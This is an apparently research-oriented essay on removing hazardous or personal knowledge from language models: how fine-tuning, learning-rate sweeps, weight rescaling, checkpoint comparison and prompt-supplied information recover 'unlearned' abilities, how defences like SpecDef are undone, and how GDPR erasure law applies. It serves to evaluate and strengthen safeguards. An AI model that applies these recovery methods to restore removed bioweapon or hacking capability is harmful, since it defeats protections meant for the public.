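In a smaller experiment on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, attacks on the weights and activations generally didn't beat Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads its prompts over several turns of conversation. This fits poorly with a claim that one of the researchers made in a talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025). He argued that fine-tuning is at least as good as any other known way to bring out a harmful ability, so a safety case for a model served by its developer could rest on resistance to fine-tuning. A safety case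 that relied on fine-tuning alone could miss harmful abilities that a user can bring out in a long conversation.

### When a failed test overstates the danger

A developer whose model fails a fine-tuning test can reply that its customers can't fine-tune the model. This can be a strong reply. After correction for guessing, the RR model in the table answered about 4% of the questions under the best prompt attack and about 55% under the best attack on its weights or activations. Using the second figure to estimate what a chatbot's users could extract might overstate the amount by a factor of more than ten.

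The gap would arise if, for example, the removal taught the model to scramble its activations whenever a question concerned Canada's capital. Training can delete this response, but a prompt can only try to avoid triggering it, and for some removals there may be no practical prompt that avoids it. The multiple-choice score may exaggerate the danger further, since choosing the right letter takes less knowledge than writing a usable answer.

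Pass-or-fail results also can't help a developer choose between methods, because in the main comparison every method that left the model usable failed. Measuring how much training each method withstands might help. Casper puts the best resistance so far at dozens of training examples.

I would not want a reader to discard the test for these reasons—

a failure is still a good reason to search harder for prompts. It is cheap to check, too. The fine-tuning attacks took between 1 and 16 passes forward and back through the model, while GCG took at least 5,120 forward passes. With RMU, the ease of fine-tuning would have been a fair warning that the failure of GCG might not last.

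A pass is more informative than a failure, provided that the model still works and the developer reports how much training it withstood. Given the Cascade result, the test should supplement the prompt tests, not replace them.

### Minimum tests for three kinds of service

For a plain text service, the developer should test every version and product that outsiders can reach, with the filters on and off, using rewordings, translations, multi-step questions, long conversations and many sampled replies to each prompt. Testers should also use the weights to search for strings that draw out the removed knowledge, because an attacker may copy one that somebody else found on a similar model. A short fine-tuning test should help them decide how long to search. If one training step brings the knowledge back, a few days without a successful prompt are not very reassuring.

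A service that exposes probabilities needs all of this, plus a check of whether the deleted answer ranks higher than it would in a model that never learned it. The testers should use every option customers have, including logit bias. If the secret is that a particular text was in the training data, the developer also needs a membership test. If the old version also exposed probabilities, customers may have saved them, so the testers should compare the two versions.

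For a service that offers fine-tuning, the tester should act as a hostile customer and request the largest training job the service accepts. One run should use harmless text, another should use text from neighbouring subjects, and a third should use part of the forget set. After the service takes its usual steps before handing over a model, such as reapplying the removal, the tester runs the text or probability tests on the result. The tester should also repeat the training on a model that never learned the forget set, to identify which answers came from the customer's own data.

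If the service does nothing after a customer fine-tunes the model, the removal has to survive the fine-tuning by itself. None of the methods McKinney and colleagues tested did so, and the method that came closest in Che and colleagues' tests left a model that could barely hold a conversation. A developer who runs such a service can't yet credibly claim that its fine-tuning customers are unable to recover the removed knowledge.

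## Models whose weights are published

Publishing a model's weights gives every attacker the access in the bottom row of the earlier grid. Anyone who downloads the file can read the activations, train the model further, feed it unusual token splits and switch off any filters that came with it. If an older version is also public, they can compare the two. The developer can't limit some users to less access, because anyone who has the file can share it.

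A developer can't withdraw access to a model's weights after publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

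The developer of a hosted model can patch it when a new attack appears, so the model only has to withstand the attacks known while it is online. Once the weights are published, the developer can't patch the copies other people have downloaded, and the model has to withstand every attack invented for as long as copies exist.

### Why the standard becomes one of cost

An attacker with the weights, enough data and enough computing power can teach a model anything that a model of its size can learn, including things it never knew. A developer who publishes the weights therefore can't promise that nobody will get the knowledge back, only that doing so will be expensive. The quantity that matters is

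$$C(M) = \min\{\text{cost}(a) : S(a, M) > \varepsilon\}$$

where $S(a, M)$ is again the share of the deleted facts that attack $a$ gets out of model $M$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest share the developer will tolerate. $C(M)$ is the cost of the cheapest attack that exceeds that share, and a model is tamper-resistant to the extent that $C(M)$ is high. Testers can only put an upper limit on it. If an attack works for $100, another may still work for $5.

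Removal also has to make the knowledge harder to recover from the model than to get elsewhere. If another free model already answers the same questions, an attacker doesn't need to attack this one.

Researchers usually count training steps or tokens, which mean little by themselves. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether collecting the training data would slow an attacker down.

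### When an attack counts as a success

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to change how a model learns after release, whereas most removal methods change what it outputs at release. Fine-tuning uses gradients to update the model, and gradients pass only through units that respond to small changes in their input. Many language models have units that barely respond when their input is strongly negative. Gradient sealing pushes selected units into that range on text about the forbidden subject, so training on such text should change the model less.

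Their first experiment shows why they thought this was necessary. They took a small model that had never seen 20 of TOFU's invented authors, applied NPO or RMU to some facts about those authors, and then trained it on other facts about them. Despite low scores at release, the models still learned. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how readily the model completed the answers, the NPO model's score rose from 0.112 to 0.326 and the RMU model's from 0.032 to 0.257.

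Under their definition, an attack succeeds if the model it produces meets two conditions on average:

$$\text{forbidden ability} > \epsilon_f \quad \text{and} \quad \text{general usefulness} > \epsilon_u$$

The second condition excludes attacks that teach a model the forbidden subject by badly damaging its other abilities. Suppose the thresholds are 40% on WMDP's biology questions and 50% on a test of general knowledge, and an attack produces a model that scores 60% on biology and 45% on general knowledge. The attack fails under this definition. But the attacker can use that model for biology and keep a copy of the developer's original for everything else, which takes only some extra storage.

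Li, Wang and colleagues justify the condition by arguing that a ruined model may score well only because it has fitted the attacker's data, not because it reused anything in the released weights. That would be a good reason in a test of whether a removal erased old knowledge, but it is a strange one here because their stated aim is to stop a model from acquiring an ability it doesn't have, and such an ability would come from the attacker's data.

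Some condition of this kind is still necessary, because a model that picks the right multiple-choice answers but can't write a coherent sentence won't help anyone through a laboratory procedure. The tester should therefore check whether the attacked model gives usable help within the forbidden subject, not whether it still knows unrelated subjects such as history.

Scoring attacks "on average" also favours the defence. An attack that reaches 70% in one run out of five and 25% in the others averages 34%, so it fails a 40% threshold. But an attacker who runs it ten times and keeps the best model has about an 89% chance of reaching 70%.

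### Recovering knowledge or teaching it

Fine-tuning may bring old knowledge back or teach it from scratch. The difference doesn't matter to an attacker, but it matters to a developer because only the return of old knowledge means that the removal failed to erase something.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried to rule out the possibility that retraining taught the model the removed facts afresh, by using text only loosely related to those facts. They used gradient ascent to remove ten of TOFU's fictitious authors from a small model. One of them had written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*, but after the removal the model gave the second title as "Tensor Law". They then trained it on questions and answers that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, and it named *Le Petit Sultan* again. In a similar test, a model recovered the name "Hermione Granger"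 after training on Harry Potter excerpts that never mentioned her. Such attacks worked more than 70% of the time after light removal, but longer removal made them harder.

They also tested hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from public articles, excluding direct answers to the test questions. GPT-4 then graded Zephyr-7B's answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.9. It averaged 1.0 after NPO and 5.1 after further training on the background paragraphs. However, the grades measured relevance, so a fluent but wrong answer could still score well.

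Background text may also teach a model enough to work out some answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by choosing facts that can't be inferred from one another. Suppose a developer removes the capitals of 100 countries from a model. A tester trains the altered model on 80 of them, then asks about the other 20, including Canada. Learning that Lima is the capital of Peru doesn't reveal the capital of Canada, but it may undo a tendency to withhold capitals. If the model then correctly names Ottawa and the other 19 capitals, they must still have been in its weights, because they weren't in the tester's training data.

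The test needs a control, since some held-out facts may be easy to guess. Deeb and Roger gave the same training to a model that had never learned their set of random birthdays. Its best score on the held-out birthdays across many settings was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that after relearning, accuracy on the forget set recovered for a wide range of removal methods but stayed at 50% for a model retrained without that set.

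In their main experiments, Deeb and Roger used the years of historical events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions from which they had removed overlaps. They altered Llama 3 8B with RMU, with a form of gradient ascent, or by training on wrong answers. They then trained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. It regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same training. (This figure includes lucky guesses. If the original had scored 70%, the altered model would have scored about 62%, which means that about 81% of the knowledge was still there.)

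The result was different for the birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning just before removing them. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the model regained less than 35% of its original accuracy, not much more than guessing would give if it had originally known nearly all the birthdays. Knowledge from a short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than knowledge from the main training run. TOFU and MUSE also teach the material by fine-tuning first, so a method that does well on them may do worse on knowledge from the main training run.

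A low score on held-out facts doesn't prove that the model has lost them. A removal might hide each capital in a different part of the model, and then relearning 80 of them wouldn't restore the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case by training a model to withhold some birthdays while still giving others from the same list. Training on part of the withheld birthdays raised accuracy on the rest from 35% to 83%, so the attack can undo at least some selective hiding. The test also doesn't suit abilities such as programming, which nobody can split into independent facts.

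A reader of Roger (2024), *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, objected that the test might be too strict. Perfectly removing Harry Potter might leave a gap that matches the missing knowledge exactly, so that a few related facts would be enough to recover the rest. Roger replied that if fine-tuning can easily recover the knowledge from such a gap, there is little reason to be confident that an attacker couldn't do the same. The objection also applies only to facts that fit together. A random birthday can't be recovered from related facts unless the gap itself encodes the date.

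### What fine-tuning does to current methods

By 2026, researchers had designed several methods to withstand fine-tuning. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked ten earlier defences at different learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The table shows how many steps some of the models needed to exceed 60% on WMDP's biology questions.

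| Defence | Score at release | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 48.2% | 93 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached in 510 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | Not reached in 510 | 46 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached in 510 | 66 |

A tester who tried only the lowest learning rate could have reported that all three defences held. None of the ten held when the learning rate was varied.

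A new defence from the same paper, SpecDef, did stop ordinary fine-tuning. It multiplies part of a weight matrix by a large number, such as 10,000, and adds a layer that divides by the same number. The model's output stays the same, but training becomes unstable, and any step large enough to teach the model something breaks it. With a factor of 10,000, every learning rate tested broke the model. The paper reports this as a success for the defence, which is fair here because the broken models scored no better than guessing on biology, so the attacker did not get even a specialised copy.

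But an attacker who knows about SpecDef can multiply the two layers together and recover the original matrix. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this, and prove a more general limit on defences that slow training in this way. The attacker can spread the factor $M$ over $k$ layers, so that each has a factor of only $M^{1/k}$. With $M = 10{,}000$ and $k = 4$, each layer has a factor of 10. The model grows in proportion to $k$, so even if the developer raises $M$ enormously, the attacker has to do only a little more work.

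Casper and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about removing knowledge after training in their August 2026 review. Fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps. Developers of defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but when other people run the attacks, the best defence has lasted several hundred steps.

Abilities seem no harder to restore than facts. Proud and Fram tried to remove the programming language Perl from Qwen3-8B without harming its Python or Bash. In all five attempts that edited a single layer, they could stop before the damage spread to the other languages, but each model then regained at least half of the lost ability after training on eight examples. Editing more layers mostly harmed the other languages first or left the model producing truncated programs.

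They also found that rounding can lead a tester to underestimate an attack. Developers usually store weights at 32-bit precision during training but release them at 16 bits, and this rounding can erase very small changes. In the gentlest attack on the Perl models, it removed 82% of the recovered ability. An attacker can avoid this loss by keeping the unrounded weights or using a higher learning rate.

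Multiple-choice scores can also overstate how much knowledge an attacker recovers. In the LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, only 40% to 47% of the answers that fine-tuning had recovered looked genuine on inspection. The others came with contradictory reasoning or gibberish. A developer who wants to know what an attacker gains should therefore read the model's full responses as well as score its choices.

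### Keeping the knowledge out of training

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning the material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove dual-use biology. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restored those classified as harmless.

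The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the methods applied after training withstood.

This attack still takes little compute. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it needs about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or roughly nine hours on one H100 graphics processor running at 40% of its peak speed. The text may be harder to get than the processor, since few people have 300 million suitable tokens.

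An easier attack is to put dangerous information in the prompt, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use information supplied this way. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's activations on harmful text, helped against this attack. But none of their defences stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information.

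How well filtering works may also depend heavily on the subject and on how the developer does it. Casper and colleagues report that it seems to work for whole scientific fields but less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies filtering to models trained on protein sequences. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the loss tended to be greater in larger models.

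In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi, in *DETER*, also used the filtered-out documents to train against the subject, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, they took one step of gradient ascent on medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make each model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

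| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

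The 20-fold improvement starts from a very low baseline. By the same estimate as before, training the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about half a minute on one H100. The improvement grows with model size, which is more encouraging if the trend continues. The largest model lost little of its ability to predict general text, but its answers got somewhat worse on biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

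Filtering alone gave way after 0.10 million tokens here and withstood 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests measured different things. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, well before it knows much medicine. On questions about medicine, the DETER model scored lower than the filtered one throughout the attack, but by the end it no longer resisted the attack better than a finer filter that removes individual medical words.

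### The same model with different weights

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) questions whether filtered models resist tampering because they lack the filtered-out knowledge. Its argument starts from the fact that different weights can produce the same output. WARP uses the same fact to hide the effect of a removal.

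Consider a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that multiplies its input by $ab$. With weights of 2 and 3 it multiplies by 6, and with weights of 1 and 6 it does the same. Now suppose an attacker wants it to multiply by 7. Training on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to the other one. With an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first step gives

$$(2 + 0.03)(3 + 0.02) \approx 6.13 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1 + 0.06)(6 + 0.01) \approx 6.37$$

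The two models behaved identically before the attack, but the second one moved almost three times as far towards the attacker's goal.

The same thing is possible in large models. A language model computes how much one token should draw on another by multiplying two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. Anyone with access to the model can multiply all the weights that produce queries by some number $\alpha$ and divide all the weights that produce keys by it. This leaves every reply unchanged and takes only one pass through part of the file, with no data.

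Now suppose a developer wants to argue that a model contains no information about the forbidden material, and that an attacker will therefore need at least $B$ training steps. Rescaling is reversible, so it can't add or destroy information. The argument must then give the same $B$ for every rescaled version of the model, including the one that learns fastest:

$$B \le \min_{\alpha} \tau(\theta_\alpha)$$

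where $\tau(\theta_\alpha)$ is the number of steps that the attack needs on the version rescaled by $\alpha$. An attacker can do the rescaling before training, so the slower versions offer no protection.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues use a small example to show that the fastest version need not be slow when a model contains no information. The input $x$ is either 1 or −1, the right answer is $x$ itself, and the model outputs $ax$ with $a = 0$. The output is always 0, so it contains no information about the right answer. The squared error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, and a single training step with a learning rate of 1 takes $a$ from 0 to 1, where the model is always right. An absence of information therefore can't guarantee that training will take more than one step.

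In that example, the attacker's data supplied the missing rule, which was simple enough to learn from one case. This method can't make a model produce a phone number it never saw unless the attacker already has the number. The argument is therefore about how fast someone can teach a model, and it doesn't weaken tests on held-out facts.

They then rescaled the *Deep Ignorance* models and trained them on WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps, with three runs for each version.

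| Model | Rescaling | Steps to 60% on the training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | $\alpha = 1/24$ | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | None | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | $\alpha = 8$ | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one, although the unfiltered model still had all of its knowledge. Rescaling also let the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one.

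Matching scores on the training questions are limited evidence, because a model can memorize those questions. On held-out questions, the filtered model was still six points behind after rescaling, compared with almost 15 before. There were only three runs, and they varied by several points, so the true gap could be zero or twice as large. The held-out questions are also not as clean as those of Deeb and Roger, who had to remove overlapping questions from WMDP before using it.

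In their introduction, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues call the resistance of the filtered models simply an artifact of how their weights are scaled. Later they limit the conclusion to these runs and this number of steps. The data support the narrower conclusion. They don't show that the filtered models contain the missing biology, or that rescaling would defeat the filter in the original attack of 10,000 steps on text related to biological threats.

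They show that the number of training steps an attack needs is not a fixed property of the model. The learning-rate study gives separate evidence. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* model was still at 47.6% after 510 steps at one learning rate, but passed 60% after about 126 steps at three times that rate, without any rescaling. A 2024 comment under Roger's post warned that earlier defences were robust only for particular ways of writing the weights.

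A developer could cheat on a step-count test by rescaling a model just before release. Testers should therefore report the least training an attack needed across learning rates, training algorithms and rescalings. Glarou and Jaggi gave their attacker the best learning rate and schedule for each model. Rescaling the DETER models would be a natural next test of the 20-fold figure.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

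The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on October 23, 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company left cyberattack material out of training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) reports that the weights were published on November 4, 12 days after the service opened.

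The omission doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still scored 48 points higher than the previous one, compared with the 57.5 points it would have gained without the omission. Most of the new hacking ability evidently didn't depend on the material that Moonshot left out. It may have come from general programming skill, which a developer can't filter out without ruining the product. Casper and colleagues had listed this as an open problem, since attacking and defending computers take much the same knowledge.

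The tests in the previous section were right for the service that opened on October 23, including the tests for hosted fine-tuning if customers could order it.

Because the weights were published on November 4, a different set of tests was needed before that date. The first test measures the hacking score with no attack and no filters. If a developer will tolerate at most 50%, a model that scores 81% has already failed, and nobody needs to fine-tune it. If 81% is acceptable and 90.5% is not, the testers should measure how much it costs to raise the score from 81% to 90.5%. They would train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot left out, using many learning rates and rescalings. They would also try putting that material in the prompt or giving the model a search tool. Held-out facts are less useful here because hacking is a skill.

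Testers should also specify the attacker's skills and resources in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers record an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run any evaluation, much as medical researchers register a trial. An attacker with $100 and a weekend would require a very different test of the same weights from an attacker with a rented data centre.

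Offering a model as a service before publishing its weights can help, because the developer can watch how people use the model while it can still withhold the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer who offers hosted fine-tuning at this stage will usually want to leave the training data unrestricted, to see realistic misuse. Twelve days is long enough for fine-tuning attacks that take hours but short for inventing new ones, since outsiders took months to work out how to undo RMU. If somebody finds a way to restore the missing hacking skills with little compute next year, Moonshot can fix its own service and publish a better model, but the copies downloaded since November 4 will not change.

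## Legal requests for deletion

A developer testing its own model can choose which attacker to defend against, but the law partly determines that choice when a person in the European Union asks a company to delete their data. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, to erase a person's data "without undue delay" if any of six grounds applies.

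Three of these grounds are likely to come up with language models: the company used the data unlawfully, the person withdraws a consent that the company relied on, or the person objects and the company has no overriding reason to keep using the data. The other three cover data that the company no longer needs, data that another law requires it to erase, and data that an online service collected from a child.

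A controller may refuse a deletion request if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, for a legal duty or official task, for public health, for legal claims, or for archives, research or statistics that deletion would seriously impair. A company could use the freedom of expression exception to defend a chatbot that reports a minister's voting record, but would struggle to use it for one that reveals a private person's address.

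The GDPR's exceptions to the right to erasure don't include cost. The GDPR also counts storage as processing, so it covers data that never leave a company's servers. It is reasonable to argue that weapons knowledge inside a served model does harm only when the model outputs it, but that argument is not by itself a sufficient response to a deletion request.

### Whether a model holds personal data

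Article 17 covers only personal data, so a company may reply that its model contains none. Hamburg's data protection authority supported this reply in a 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores fragments of words and the relations between them, not records about people. On this view, a person can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not from the model.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, disagreed in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It held that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them, and that regulators have to decide case by case. They should accept that a model is anonymous only if it passes two tests:

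1. The likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
2. The likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

Both tests cover every means that the controller "or another person" is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB cites *Breyer*, a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, for the word "insignificant". The court regarded the risk of identifying someone as insignificant if doing so is illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. This resembles the cost standard for published weights, except that a legal prohibition can also count in the developer's favour.

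The opinion is about anonymity. It helps decide whether the GDPR applies to a model, but it doesn't specify how a company should erase data or how thorough the removal has to be.

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and an erasure request can't apply to the weights, though it can still apply to the stored training data and chat logs. The company has to provide evidence that the model is anonymous, because the EDPB does not accept a mere assertion.

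A model that is not anonymous may still hold no data about the person asking for deletion. Both likelihoods must be insignificant for *any* person in the training data, so a model that outputs one man's address is not anonymous, even if it reveals nothing about ten million others. The obvious next step, which the EDPB doesn't take, is to apply both tests to the person who made the request. Without this step, a model that outputs one man's address would give everyone else a claim to have something erased from the weights.

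Most large chatbots probably need this second step. The EDPB holds that a model can't be anonymous if its developer designed it to supply personal data from its training when asked about a specific person. A general assistant that answers questions about politicians and athletes arguably fits that description.

In 2018, Austria's data protection authority accepted that an insurer had erased a customer's records by making them anonymous instead of destroying them. The authority required that neither the insurer nor anyone else be able to restore the link to the customer without disproportionate effort, but it did not require that restoring the link be impossible forever. The case did not involve language models, but if regulators reasoned the same way about weights, a developer could comply without retraining by making both likelihoods insignificant for the person concerned.

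### The attacker in the opinion

The EDPB doesn't rank attackers by access, but much of its wording corresponds to the levels used so far.

| Wording in the opinion | Access it implies |
|---|---|
| Obtaining personal data from queries | Text, and output probabilities where the service returns them |
| Extracting personal data directly, with little or no use of the query interface | Weights and activations |
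| Means of "the controller" | Weights, training data and any stored old versions |
| Means of "another person", including unintended third parties | Whatever a release, a leak or a theft would give them |

Text-only tests therefore cover only part of what a regulator should look at. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks to test, and this usually requires access to the model's probabilities. It also points out that measures applied to a model's outputs may make queries less revealing without affecting direct extraction. A filter on a chatbot's replies is one such measure.

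The strongest attacker in the table is the company itself. It holds the weights and can read a middle layer with one run of the model, so it can't easily argue that an attack would take disproportionate effort. It would have to argue that nobody there is likely to try. That argument is more convincing for a locked archive that three people can open than for a model that hundreds of engineers work with every day.

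A fair test counts only what the model adds to the controller's prior knowledge. If the controller still has the page from which the model learned an address, any employee can look the address up there, but this reveals nothing about the model. The controller should also erase the page, but that is a separate duty.

Under the opinion, regulators should consider additional information that would allow identification and may be available to the person attempting it. An old checkpoint fits that description well, although the opinion doesn't mention attacks that compare two versions of a model.

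The EDPB allows regulators to consider different levels of testing and resistance to attack for public and internal models. An unknown number of people can access a public model, using an unknown range of methods, while only employees can use an internal one. Restricted access can therefore lower the standard, but the company must still consider unintended disclosure. It should also take account of technological developments, which is harder when the weights are published because the developer can't patch the copies.

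The EDPB concludes that withstanding well-known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks, which matches the earlier conclusion about failed attacks.

### Whose means count

The words "or another person" are central to a dispute over EU law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. One change would have added a paragraph to the definition of personal data. Under the text in the National Law Review, information would not be personal for an entity that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. Under a further sentence, reproduced by Mondaq, the information would not become personal for that entity merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

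The Commission presented this as a clarification of case law. The law firm White & Case (2026) contrasts *Breyer*, which it reads broadly, with *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment. In the later case, an EU banking authority had sent coded comments to a consultancy and kept the key. The court held that whether such comments are personal data can depend on whether the recipient could identify who wrote them.

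The effect on the choice of attacker is easy to write down. Let $L(p)$ be the likelihood that $p$ gets a person's data out of a model, using means that $p$ is reasonably likely to use. Let $P$ be the controller and everyone else who might try. Under a broad reading of the existing definition, what matters is

$$\max_{p \in P} L(p)$$

whereas under the Commission's definition, an entity $e$ would have to consider only $L(e)$. Since $e$ belongs to $P$, its own likelihood can never be the larger of the two.

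Suppose a shop builds a customer-service chatbot on a developer's hosted model. The developer has access to the weights and could extract a certain address 30% of the time. The shop can only exchange text with the model and could extract the address 0.01% of the time. On the broad reading, the shop is using a model that holds personal data. Under the Commission's definition, the shop could argue that the model holds no personal data with respect to the shop, so the shop has nothing in the model to erase.

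The developer would gain less, because it has the most access of anyone. But if it published the weights, it could use the sentence about later recipients to argue that people who download the model and attack it don't count. These are the attackers who make publication risky. (The formula exaggerates the change a little, because *EDPS v SRB* has already made the existing law partly relative.)

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argued that the broader test is needed to cover people who can be identified by inference or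 by linking datasets. Several of the attacks on language models use these methods.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, soon dropped the new definition. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that a draft dated February 20 removed it completely. In the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), a collection of comments from March, Austria welcomed keeping the old definition, while Sweden wanted to continue working towards a new one.

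Part of the idea survived elsewhere in the Council's drafts. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) proposed a new Article 29a, under which the EDPB would advise on when coded data stop being identifiable for people other than the controller. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, went further in a recital, or explanatory paragraph. Controllers and processors (firms that handle data on a controller's behalf) would assess identifiability by considering their own "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities". In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained that the Council was cutting the law's text, adding to the recitals and leaving more of the interpretation to the regulators.

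National ambassadors agreed on the Council's position on October 21, 2026, but accounts of it differ. White reports that it keeps the existing definition, while Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes a relative definition backed by a new article on pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, calls the definition outwardly unchanged. All three could be right if the position follows the April and May drafts, which left the definition alone and put the relative elements around it.

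None of this is law yet, and the two sides can't negotiate until the European Parliament settles its position, which Rudl expects in February. A company that receives a request in December 2026 still has to consider other people's means as well as its own.

Another part of the package could affect the grounds for requesting deletion. According to noyb's *AI*, a statement by a privacy campaign group, the Council's text would generally treat AI development as a legitimate interest that justifies using personal data. The group complains that the text's safeguards, including the right to object, would apply even without it. If the provision became law, fewer people could claim that a company had trained on their data unlawfully, so more would have to rely on the right to object. A company can refuse an objection if it shows compelling reasons.

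### Removal, suppression and the limits of elicitation

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that requests for deletion tend to mix. Removal takes the influence of particular training data out of a model, most reliably by retraining. Suppression keeps particular content out of the model's outputs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other, so a test that tries to elicit a fact can wrongly suggest either that the data's influence remains or that it is gone.

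Suppose a company retrains its model without a newspaper page that gave a woman's address, and the model still produces the address. The model may have learned it from an online directory that stayed in the training data. In that case the company chose too small a forget set, because Article 17 covers the person's data and not just one document. Or the model may have inferred the address by combining a story that places her house beside the village lighthouse with a map of the village. Cooper and colleagues call this latent information, since no training document states it. An elicitation test can't distinguish between the two cases.

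The legal position in the second case is uncertain. The EDPB counts inferred data as personal data that somebody may extract, whether or not the inference is accurate. So the address in the reply is probably personal data, even though the company has deleted every copy it trained on. The company could also remove the lighthouse story, or suppress the answer.

The point about accuracy also applies to removal methods that make a model give a wrong answer. If the model now gives a false address for the woman, a test that looks only for the true one would count the removal as a success. But the false address may still be personal data about her, and somebody else may live there.

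The opposite error occurs when a model stores the address but the address never appears in its output. The EDPB's direct-extraction test is meant to detect this, so testers need to use the weights.

Regulators nevertheless allow suppression in some cases. The 2025 guidance from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, treats retraining as the fuller response to a request but accepts output filters where retraining would be disproportionate. The CNIL prefers general rules that prevent a service from producing personal data to a blacklist of people who asked for erasure. That preference makes sense given the attack by Au and colleagues, who used a model's odd refusals to work out whose data the developer had removed.

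The EDPB also mentions techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data, but it lists them among extra safeguards that can help a company justify using the data in the first place. Their inclusion in that list does not mean that suppression satisfies Article 17.

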